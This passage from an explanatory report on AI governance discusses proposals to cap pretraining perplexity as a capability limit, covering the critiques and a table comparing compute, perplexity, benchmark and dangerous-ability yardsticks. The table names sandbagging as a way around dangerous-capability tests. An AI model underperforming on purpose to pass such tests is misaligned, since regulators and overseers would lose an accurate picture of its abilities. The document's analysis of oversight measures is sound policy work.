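and perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed agreed limits on 30 November, with safeguards required before each step up.

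Perplexity is attractive for certification because testers measure it before anyone adds a scaffold, so there is no choice of tools or number of attempts to argue about. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to collaborate on shared measures, but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Lorica adds that Anthropic thinks a limit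 on the first stage would push developers to get more from the second, which has its own alignment problems.

The evidence supports Kaplan on this. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A certificate based on perplexity would have put GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in about the same tier, even though they are very different models.

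Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of the effect from 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, while the best open models overall gained 13.3. If the same held for the leading closed models, a perplexity cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once a cap had pushed all effort into other methods.

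Losses per token are also hard to compare across developers because their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 190, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.68. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and Ivanov made a similar correction.

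Gaming is harder to fix. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that occurs, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, so they would need to inspect the training data and try to elicit hidden abilities, which is the problem that perplexity seemed to avoid. Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would save up better training methods and use them all at once when the limit rose. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm.

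### Combining the yardsticks

Each yardstick suits a different stage of the process.

| Yardstick | When it is known | Main way around it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Heavy inference spending, reuse of existing models | Deciding who must test |
| Perplexity | After the first stage of training | Later training, distorted predictions | Deciding when to stop and run new tests |
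| General benchmark index | After training | Weak elicitation, specialist models | Finding models that need closer study |
| Tests of a dangerous ability | After training | Weak elicitation, sandbagging | Triggering safeguards; clearing a model only with an allowance, declared assumptions and an expiry date |

Compute thresholds and capability tests can also be used to correct one another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes keeping compute as the trigger and using capability tests to update the threshold. If a new model performed as well as the previous best model with a tenth of the compute, regulators could lower the threshold accordingly.

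*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) combines the measures more strictly, by assigning each model the highest tier that any of them indicates. A low test score therefore can't lower a tier set by compute, so a developer would gain much less from choosing a weak scaffold. But a large, harmless model would stay in a high tier however badly it did on the tests, and keeping such models out of high tiers was one of the main reasons for using test scores.
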